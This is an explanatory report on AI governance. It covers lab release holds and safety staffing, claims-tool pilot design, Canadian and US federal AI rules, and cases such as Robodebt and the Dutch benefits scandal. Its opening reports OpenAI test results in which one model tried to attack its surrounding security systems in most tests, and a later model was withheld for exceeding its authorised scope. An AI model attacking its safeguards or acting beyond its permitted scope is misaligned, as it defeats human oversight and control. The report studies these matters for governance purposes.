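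OpenAI justified the release partly with a test based on the July incident. The company gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they tried to attack the security systems around them instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and particularly emphasised how well it stayed within its given scope. OpenAI ran the tests itself in a simulated setting, and they covered one kind of misbehaviour.

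### Withholding release

Within a month, OpenAI reportedly had trouble with the same quality in a later version. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), in the newsletter Moveable Feed, says the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. If the reports are right, good behaviour in one version did not guarantee it in the next, and OpenAI needed to test the new one from scratch.

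Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models for a different reason. According to Freedom Bunker, the company first wants to get better at flagging misuse. It could therefore lift the hold by improving detection, without further work on the model itself. When a model exceeds its instructions, the fault is in the model, and its developer may have to train it further before a release makes sense.

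A developer that withholds a release loses sales and possibly its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That was nearly three times as long as the minimum delay to pretraining. Anthropic may lose less from the current hold because it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so its customers had three-week-old models when it announced the hold.

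Even during the hold, the 14-day rule lets staff use the withheld model from the fifteenth day to help build a more capable one, unless Anthropic restricts internal use separately. An executive who withholds a model because of its behaviour should decide at the same time what her researchers may do with it. Internal research is less of a worry when a model is held back only because outsiders might misuse it.

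### Moving staff to safety work

Executives can also move staff to safety work during a delay. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August.

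Anthropic says its staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, and a single unguarded route to the model weights could matter more than thousands of minor faults. UA.News adds that the company is gradually replacing other suppliers' software components with its own, slow work that a company under pressure to release a model tends to put off.

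Moving staff to safety work slows work on new models, and this is probably the hardest of the seven downsides to see from outside. Losing a hundred engineers matters much more to a team of 300 than to a team of 3,000. Managers can also quietly reverse the move by sending people back to their old teams one at a time, whereas a company that restarts a big training run may have to explain itself. Moving staff "indefinitely" sets neither an end date nor a minimum. Boards that want the change to last could ask every quarter how many people are doing safety work.

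OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If so, the share of computing power a company gives to safety may come to matter more than the number of staff it moves there. The remaining staff would have to judge whether those models are trustworthy.

### What rivals and investors did meanwhile

Signing a letter that called for "pacing" evidently left companies free to keep their release schedules. All the frontier developers had signed it by August, according to Axios, yet Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs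 of recursive self-improvement".

This lends some support to Amodei's view that holding back is expensive, although it's hard to separate the effect of a pause from the ordinary gains and losses among rivals that release something new every few weeks. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was also short compared with the months that Anthropic says it held back Mythos.

Anthropic's share price rose after its announcement. The week before, the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83. On 30 November they opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. Amodei's essay may explain only part of the rise. According to Tech Trenches, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay a month earlier, so investors who read it had already had time to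 take the delay into account.

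## What executives can do when their organisation adopts AI

An executive whose organisation adopts AI can make her decisions in an order that keeps the systems easy to stop. First she lists the systems already in use, sorts them by the harm they could do, and names one person with the authority to stop each. She then pilots any system that could do serious harm, using a comparison group and a stopping rule. If the pilot goes well, she widens use in steps, keeps the old process until the new one has been shown to work, and signs a supplier contract that she can end.

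A hypothetical insurer settles 10,000 small household claims a month and wants an AI system to draft each decision for a claims handler to approve or change.

### Listing, sorting and naming

The list will probably be longer than the executive expects. Her purchasing department knows about the claims tool, but perhaps not about the free chatbot that one team uses for letters, or the summary feature that a supplier added last year to software the insurer already had. Each entry needs to cover what the system does, who uses it, whose data goes in and what happens when it is wrong. Staff will answer more honestly if she promises not to punish anyone for what they report.

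Executives can sort AI tools by how badly a wrong output could hurt someone and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it. A tool that writes up internal meetings can go ahead with a few rules about confidential data. A tool that labels customers as likely fraudsters calls for much more caution, because a customer may lose her insurance cover and never learn why. A tool that assesses claims falls in between, as long as a claims handler really makes the decision.

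Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes how Australia's largest lender sorts proposed AI systems by risk. Teams screen each system early, and specialists and senior leaders review those that may need closer oversight before development begins. Someone independent of the developer then checks the model according to its risk rating, and an authorised person must approve it before deployment. The bank also wants to identify the employees accountable for each system.

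The person accountable for an AI system may not have the power to stop it. Executives should give one person the authority to switch it off the same day without asking anyone, because a committee may take days to meet. That person needs a deputy to cover absences, and their bonus should not depend on the rollout. The organisation also has to build a way to shut the system down. Commonwealth Bank says its safety measures "may include" ways to shut a model down or fall back on something else. Executives should insist on both for riskier systems.

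### A pilot large enough to find the fault

Many pilots have no comparison group. The insurer could create one by having a computer assign each new claim at random, so that handlers see the AI's draft for half of them and work as before on the rest. Comparing the tool's error rate in May with last winter's would be less reliable, because winter brings burst pipes and storm damage, which are harder to settle. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomised trial inside one company, in which software developers with AI finished a task about 21% faster than those without. Such a trial gives good evidence about speed on the task, but not about what happens over the following year to the colleagues who have to check the extra work.

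Suppose the insurer's handlers now get 4% of claims wrong, and the executive would not accept 6%. The number of claims she needs in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

- p₁ is the present error rate, 0.04.
- p₂ is the rate she wants to be able to detect, 0.06.
- z₁ is 1.96, the value for a two-sided 5% test. If the two ways of working were equally good, such a test would wrongly report a difference in 5% of pilots.
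- z₂ is 0.84, the value for 80% power, which means that the test would report a real rise to 6% in 80% of pilots.

This gives 7.85 × 0.0948 / 0.0004, or about 1,860 claims in each group. This is much larger than the 320 replies in the energy supplier's pilot because that supplier was looking for a mistake that should never happen. The insurer's old process also makes mistakes, so the insurer has to find out whether the new one makes more.

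A pilot with 200 claims in each group is too small to reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%. The manager would see about 12 errors with the tool and 8 without, and the test would miss the difference about 85% of the time. In roughly one pilot in five, the AI group would have no more errors than the other. A pilot of this size can reliably detect only a rise to about 11%. If the manager adopted the tool because of that pilot and the error rate did rise to 6%, the insurer would make 200 more wrong decisions every month.

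The 3,720 claims would arrive in about 11 days. Checking them takes longer, because somebody has to review every decision in both groups without knowing which had an AI draft. At ten minutes a claim, that is 620 hours of work, which the executive should count when deciding whether the delay is worthwhile. If she cannot spare the time, she can settle for detecting a rise to 8%, which takes about 550 claims in each group. An insurer with 200 claims a month would need a year and a half for the full pilot, and may do better to use the tool only as a second opinion.

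The formula assumes that errors on different claims are independent. If the insurer gave the tool to ten handlers and withheld it from ten others, one careless handler could skew a whole group's results, and the pilot would need more claims.

The insurer could adopt a rule that ends the pilot at once if the tool leads a handler to refuse a valid claim from someone whose home is uninhabitable. Otherwise, the checkers would count errors once, at the end, and the insurer would not widen use of the tool if the AI group had significantly more errors than the comparison group. If the comparison group had 74 errors, the cut-off would be 100. Counting every week and stopping at the first significant result would be a mistake, because five such counts raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

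Even if both groups had 74 errors, the tool's true error rate could still be about 1.3 percentage points higher than the handlers' own. With 200 claims, the uncertainty would be nearly 4 points. The executive should decide beforehand how many extra errors, if any, the savings could justify.

### Widening use, and being able to go back

A tool that does well in a pilot can still do worse in wider use. The handlers who took part may have been volunteers who read every draft closely, and the claims in January will differ from those in the pilot. So the insurer might give the tool to one office, then to half the handlers, then to all of them, and keep checking a sample at each step. It should also track how long claims wait for a handler, because the tool can produce drafts faster than handlers can read them.

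After the last step, the insurer could still send 5% of claims, or 500 a month, to handlers working without the tool. This would maintain a comparison group and keep some staff in practice. The insurer would have to pay for two processes for a while, and managers who promised savings this year will want to drop the old one early. The executive can resist by tying job cuts to a date and a result, such as six months of error rates no worse than before.

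The insurer's contract with its supplier determines how easily the executive can reverse the deployment. The pilot tested one version of the model, and a supplier that hosts the model can replace it overnight. The insurer should therefore ask for notice of any change and time to run a smaller pilot on the new version. The contract should also require the supplier to report incidents within a fixed number of hours and to hand over its logs. It should let the insurer export its data in a usable form and stop using the model for safety reasons without paying for the rest of the term. These terms have to cover the pilot if it uses real claims. The insurer has the most bargaining power just before it buys licences for everyone.

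### Rollouts that companies reversed

In 2025 Commonwealth Bank had to reverse its decision to cut 45 customer service jobs. In June it had launched a voice bot that screened incoming calls and passed callers to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank announced the cuts in July, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, and the Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

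On 21 August, after a three-week review, the bank kept the roles. It apologised and told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it should have been more thorough. The union said staff could keep their jobs, move within the bank or still take redundancy.

Both claims about the calls could have been true, because the bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week while customers rang more often for other reasons. The bank could have measured the bot's effect by sending a random tenth of callers straight to staff. The Finance Sector Union says the bank never gave it evidence for the figure. Even if the figure is right, 2,000 calls a week is only about nine per working day for each of 45 people. Each call would have had to take about three-quarters of an hour to fill their time, so the bank must have either counted on other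 savings too or miscalculated.

The checks that Commonwealth Bank now describes mostly cover whether a model performs as intended. The bank's mistake was a separate one, misjudging whether it could do without the people who used to do the work.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats within a month and did the work of 700 people. It stopped hiring for more than a year. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was lower quality. Klarna started recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* points out that his statement seems to contradict Klarna's earlier figures, which showed steady customer satisfaction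 and a fall in the time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two. Either the figures got worse later or they didn't measure what had gone wrong.

Klarna only partly reversed course, though press accounts often call this a U-turn. By November 2025 it estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). If that is roughly right, the chatbot was worth keeping, and Klarna's mistake was waiting so long to hire people for the calls the chatbot handled badly.

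Ford relied on AI for quality control, but many of its most experienced engineers had left before anyone built what they knew into the systems, according to Assembly Magazine. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it". Over three years Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, says that warranty and recall costs are falling and that this helps save hundreds of millions of dollars, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Nobody outside Ford can tell how much of the saving comes from the engineers. Ford has not said that it dismissed all 350 because of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*.

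It is hard to know how common such reversals are, partly because companies don't always announce them, according to the Associated Press' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*. IBTimes UK cites a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, in which 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. The most common reason they gave was that AI could not replace workers' knowledge of the organisation. The figure counts managers' recollections, so it does not mean that a third of companies reversed a cut. Robert Half also makes money when companies hire.

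### What happens when leaders set a target

Some executives order their staff to adopt AI quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such order at a mid-sized software company, using records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before they go into the product.

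The company hit the target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the order went out, but it rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The table gives the study's figures for the other changes.

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
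| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The target counted only merged changes, so it reflected none of this. Developers do not seem to have cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request got larger. The share of changes that staff later undid did not rise, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and any gradual decline in code quality.

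The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then compared that change with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Its preferred estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and two stricter methods gave much smaller and less certain effects. The study also cannot show whether the company's order to use AI worked, because the order reached everyone on the same day and developers might have taken up the tools anyway. The company put no limit on spending. Output rose 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, which was not statistically significant, so the gain is likely to be smaller for organisations with old software.

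AI tools can increase the code developers write much more than the software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted successive AI tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. The researchers think that human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching apps, limits the gain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work. Because this is below 1, even unlimited code would raise releases only up to a limit unless people could also do the later work faster. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise.

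The study matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. This shows well how the gain shrinks between writing code and releasing it. But these developers chose to adopt AI, so the study doesn't directly measure what happens when people are ordered to use it. It also leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, and it measures quality only through signs such as ratings and downloads.

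In both studies, the people who check the work became the bottleneck. Executives can then hire or free up more reviewers, let staff produce less, or let more work through without human review. The software company mostly chose the last option. He et al. advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for review as well as output.

Usage targets, such as the share of staff who log in each week, are worse still, because employees can meet them by opening the tool and ignoring it. Such targets may also lead managers to penalise employees who sensibly refuse to use a tool. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues. Engineers who have seen colleagues dismissed for this are unlikely to say that a tool is making their work worse.

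### A stop power that nobody exercises

Someone given the power to stop an AI deployment may still never use it, perhaps because she is junior to the executive who sponsored the project or hears only from the project team. If the union's account is right, team leaders at Commonwealth Bank were answering phones in the same weeks that the bank was telling staff it needed fewer of them. Anyone with the power to pause the job cuts could have found this out by spending a morning in the call centre.

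Stopping a deployment is less personal when the conditions for stopping were written down in advance. The software company could have ruled that it would not extend its AI tools while people reviewed fewer than 80% of pull requests. Its own records would have shown that the share had fallen below that threshold, and nobody would have had to accuse a colleague's project of failing.

The insurer can also rehearse a shutdown. Once a quarter, on a quiet morning, the person with the authority to stop the claims tool switches it off for two hours while the handlers work without it. If she needs 40 minutes to find out who has the administrator's password, the insurer can fix that before the tool starts refusing valid claims.

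## What public officials can do when government uses AI

Someone wrongly refused by a public housing agency usually has nowhere else to apply, whereas a customer who distrusts her insurer's claims tool can change insurer. The head of the agency therefore has reason to demand more of a system before it goes live. Suppose a housing agency wants software to rank applicants by urgency. Its head can require six things first.

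- An impact assessment is a written review of whom the software may harm and how staff will prevent it.
- An independent review means that someone who neither built nor chose the software checks it.
- A notice tells applicants that software helps to rank them.
- A route of appeal leads to a person who can change the ranking.
- An entry in a public register lets journalists, researchers and lawyers find out that the system exists.
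- A signed waiver names the official who let the agency skip any of the other five.

People can't appeal a ranking they don't know about, so appeals depend on notice. Canada and the United States both require federal bodies to take most of the measures on this list, but they differ in how they decide which systems need them.

### Canada's scoring system

Federal departments in Canada calculate a score for automated systems under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies to any system, tool or statistical model that helps make an administrative decision affecting a client's legal rights, privileges or interests, including software that only assists an official.

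Before launch, the senior official in charge of the programme must complete and publish an impact assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire that produces a score in four steps.

1. The answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw score of at most 169. Questions about data and about the effects on people carry 107 of those points.
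2. The answers to 41 questions about safeguards add up to a mitigation score of at most 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four impact levels.

The table shows some of what each level triggers, in the directive's 2024 wording.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
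|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Up to 25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76% or more |
| Outside expert review, published | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person | A person |
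| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government has since amended and renumbered the directive. The May 2026 questionnaire still uses four levels and ties expert review and human involvement to them. A 2025 Government of Canada guide confirms that review starts at Level II.

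Approval is the strongest control in the table, because a Level IV system stays off until ministers approve it. But a small difference in the score can remove the need for approval. For example, a system for assessing disability payments with a raw score of 95, or 56%, is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the launch. If the department has 62 points of safeguards, the score falls to about 81, or 48%. That puts the system at Level II, where neither requirement applies. With the same safeguards, any raw score between about 86 and 99 also drops from Level III to Level II.

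One argument for the deduction is that it rewards departments for putting safeguards in place early. But safeguards mostly make a wrong decision less likely, and do little for the person who receives one. When the raw score is above 50%, a department head could keep the Level III requirements even if the deduction would allow lower ones.

Another weakness is that, under the instructions, staff who do not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A team that never asked its supplier where the training data came from could therefore end up at a lower level than a team that asked and got a worrying answer. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the deduction with good marks elsewhere.

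Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again just before launch, to check that the answers describe the system they built. They must update it when the system's functions or scope change. A department that ignores the directive may face any measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate under Canada's financial administration law.

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

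On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises US federal agencies for the president, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. It presumes that uses in 15 categories are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, parole, eligibility for benefits and federal hiring.

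For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

- test the system before deployment, in conditions that reflect real use;
- complete an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer who took no part in development and the signature of the person accepting the risk;
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in performance;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
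- give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

The list does not include notice to applicants. At Level II and above, a Canadian applicant learns that software played a part in her case, while an American may have to find out from the agency's public inventory of AI uses. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so an American applicant probably could not enforce it in court.

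Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices, and after that had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. They can lawfully avoid this in three ways. An official can argue in writing that a use in a presumed category is not really high-impact. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that decision, must certify the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible.

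Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, based on inquiries to 28 agencies, found that the Department of Energy was one of the only agencies with a waiver. It covered a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department does not class as high-impact. Reclassifying systems was more common. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records system was no longer high-impact, and Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products.

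The table combines those findings with figures on the 2025 inventories from FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

| Agency | High-impact uses in its 2025 inventory | Reported position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% | Says it complied for 90 deployed uses; moved four back to development or retired them |
| Justice | 36% | No public update |
| Homeland Security | 23% | No public update |
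| Health and Human Services | 2 of nearly 450 | No public update |
| NASA | 1 of 425 | Says safeguards are in place; its inventory shows the independent review unfinished |

Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, says 59% of its AI uses could seriously affect someone, while the health department says under 1% of its own could. That gap is hard to believe, though the two may read the definition differently. The health department dropped the stricter label from an office assistant such as Copilot, which seems reasonable. It also dropped the label from a Palantir tool that analyses data about the parents or guardians of children separated from their families, which is much harder to defend. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions about its process.

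These labels matter more as government uses more AI. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the 2025 total at about 3,600 uses, roughly 9% of them retired. Some of the increase comes from better reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it started counting research projects.

### When a human reviewer changes the label

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, tried to define "principal basis" for recruitment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM concluded that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer is mostly not high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official "independently reviews supporting data" and the logic of a recommendation before adopting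 it, the decision is based on the official's review rather than the software.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that software which summarises and recommends candidates will clearly influence who gets the job, yet no one would have to test it first. The memorandum gives OPM's reading some support, because Vought accepts that AI can form part of a decision without being its principal basis. But he also writes that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Whether OPM's reading holds therefore depends on whether the official actually reviews the evidence herself.

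Agencies may not have the staff for human review. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency head who is told that human review makes a system low-risk can ask how many files each reviewer reads in a day and how often reviewers disagree with the software. If each reviewer reads 150 files a day and almost never disagrees, the system should probably count as high-impact.

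### Buying as a means of control

An agency that buys its software can write many of these controls into the contract. Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems, including every released version, when necessary for an audit, investigation or court case. Departments must also be able to have outside experts do the testing. A supplier's trade secrets prevented such a check when the Wisconsin court considered COMPAS, but could not do so under these terms.

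When an agency can't access the code, Vought suggests sending queries to the system and studying the answers, or giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. He also warns agencies to make sure suppliers don't train on the test data. A sensible agency would keep a few hundred past cases for testing that no supplier has seen.

On 28 September 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, issued a clause for contracts involving large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can run its own assessments of a model and suspend its use at any time. GSA's June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, suppliers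 must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering them, and must delete the data when the contract ends. They must also provide an audit trail for models that work through intermediate steps. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that suppliers must also disclose changes to the model, even if another company controls it.

Ending a contract can still be expensive. If the government terminates because the supplier is at fault, the supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order. If removing a $2m system costs $800,000, the supplier pays at most $500,000 and the agency pays the other $300,000. That expense may lead officials to keep a bad system longer. An agency can reduce it by buying in smaller steps.

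The audit trail is also limited because it summarizes recorded steps and omits the model's internal reasoning. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause's definition of the system's output excludes logs and metadata, which an applicant's lawyer would want if the applicant appealed a year later. An agency may also have a legal duty to preserve the material it relied on, since the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that AI material can become a federal record when an agency uses it in making decisions. Officials should therefore arrange to keep copies before the contract starts, or at the latest before the supplier deletes anything.

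The clause binds only suppliers that sell language models through GSA, and officials decide whether to add it to existing contracts. Officials could also abuse the clause. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worries about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause lets officials suspend a model at any time, whether because it invented case law or because they dislike its answers about vaccines.

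### Two Dutch systems

Amsterdam stopped an AI welfare system before fully deploying it, but the Dutch tax authority kept using a similar system for years after people warned about it.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous claims, and left out nationality and gender. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. In early tests the model still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted the weight of different groups in the training data.

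Then the city tried the model on live applications for three months in 2023. The bias came back in another form, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the ones that needed a closer look. The city dropped it that November, after spending roughly €500,000 of its own money and €35,000 on consultants.

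The pilot served its purpose because the city had said in advance what the model was supposed to improve, measured it, and acted on the results. Some would still call it a waste, and a council representing welfare recipients had opposed the idea from the start. Dropping the model did not make the old process fair, however. Caseworkers still chose whom to investigate, and the first model had probably learned its bias from records of their earlier choices.

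In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a model to select benefit applications for checking, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. An official reviewed each selected file without knowing why the model had selected it. Parents who lacked proof for a small part of their costs often had to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

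In 2017, a legal adviser inside the Dutch tax authority wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, and the national ombudsman published a critical report on its treatment of 232 families. Neither could order the authority to stop. The highest administrative court continued to let it demand full repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Australian officials also kept the Robodebt scheme running despite legal warnings.

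The algorithm was only one cause. Parliament had written a harsh law, officials applied it strictly, and judges let them. Better software would have sent fewer innocent parents into that process, but the process would have been just as brutal. A person reviewed every file, as Canada requires at Level III, but this protected nobody because the reviewer could not tell what she was supposed to check.

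The government later promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. Amsterdam's whole experiment cost about as much as paying that minimum to 18 parents.

### Bans on particular uses

Officials can also rule out a use altogether. The best-known attempts involve face recognition, which police use to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of faces. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to bar its own departments from using it, and Boston followed in 2020.

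Some of these bans did not last.

| Place | Restriction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California | Three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras, from 2020 | Expired at the start of 2023 |
| Virginia | Local police needed specific permission from the legislature, from 2021 | The legislature allowed use again, with conditions, in 2022 |
| New Orleans | City ban, from December 2020 | The council allowed searches in violent crime cases in 2022 |

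Rising crime gave politicians in Virginia and New Orleans a reason to change their minds. California's moratorium expired because legislators did not renew it. An expiry date is useful if someone has to report on the evidence before then. Otherwise the ban ends without anyone having to argue that the technology has improved.

Some police forces have obtained facial recognition results from others despite local bans. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force since the city's ban, and that San Francisco police had asked other agencies for at least five. A year later it reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, although the city allowed only searches for particular suspects. To be effective, a city's ban needs to cover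 requests to other forces and private firms, and someone outside the police needs to read the records of those requests.

A city can bind only its own staff. Department of Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person and match the face against a database. San Francisco's ordinance does not stop federal agents from using the app there.

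## How leaders can keep people thinking critically

Leaders need to hear from staff who think a system is a mistake before launching it, and they need the people who use it to notice its errors once it is running. Australia's government continued its Robodebt scheme, which claimed money from welfare recipients who often owed nothing, despite having valid objections on file for years.

### How Robodebt outlasted its critics

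Robodebt used automated arithmetic, not AI. The system compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people declared when they claimed benefits. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, it spread the yearly figure evenly across the period. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and she would get a bill. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

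Officials used to review about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). From September 2016 the government sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

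The table lists the main warnings. The entry for January 2017 comes from InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023), and the rest come from the commission's overview.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging fitted the law | A note to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal written for Cabinet by 3 March said it would not, and left out averaging |
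| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people made contact | The government launched nationally without properly evaluating the pilots |
| January 2017 | A lawyer at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, called the arguments for averaging "weak" and urged outside advice | Averaging continued |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts that rested on averaging | The department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the decisions |
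| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

The welfare package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.75 billion in debts.

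In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, asked the Department of Social Services whether the scheme was legal. Serena Wilson, a senior official there, left the 2014 legal advice out of the first reply, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). The Ombudsman saw the advice only after pressing for more information. He accepted the department's explanation and reported that the system raised accurate debts. Ministers then used his report to answer critics.

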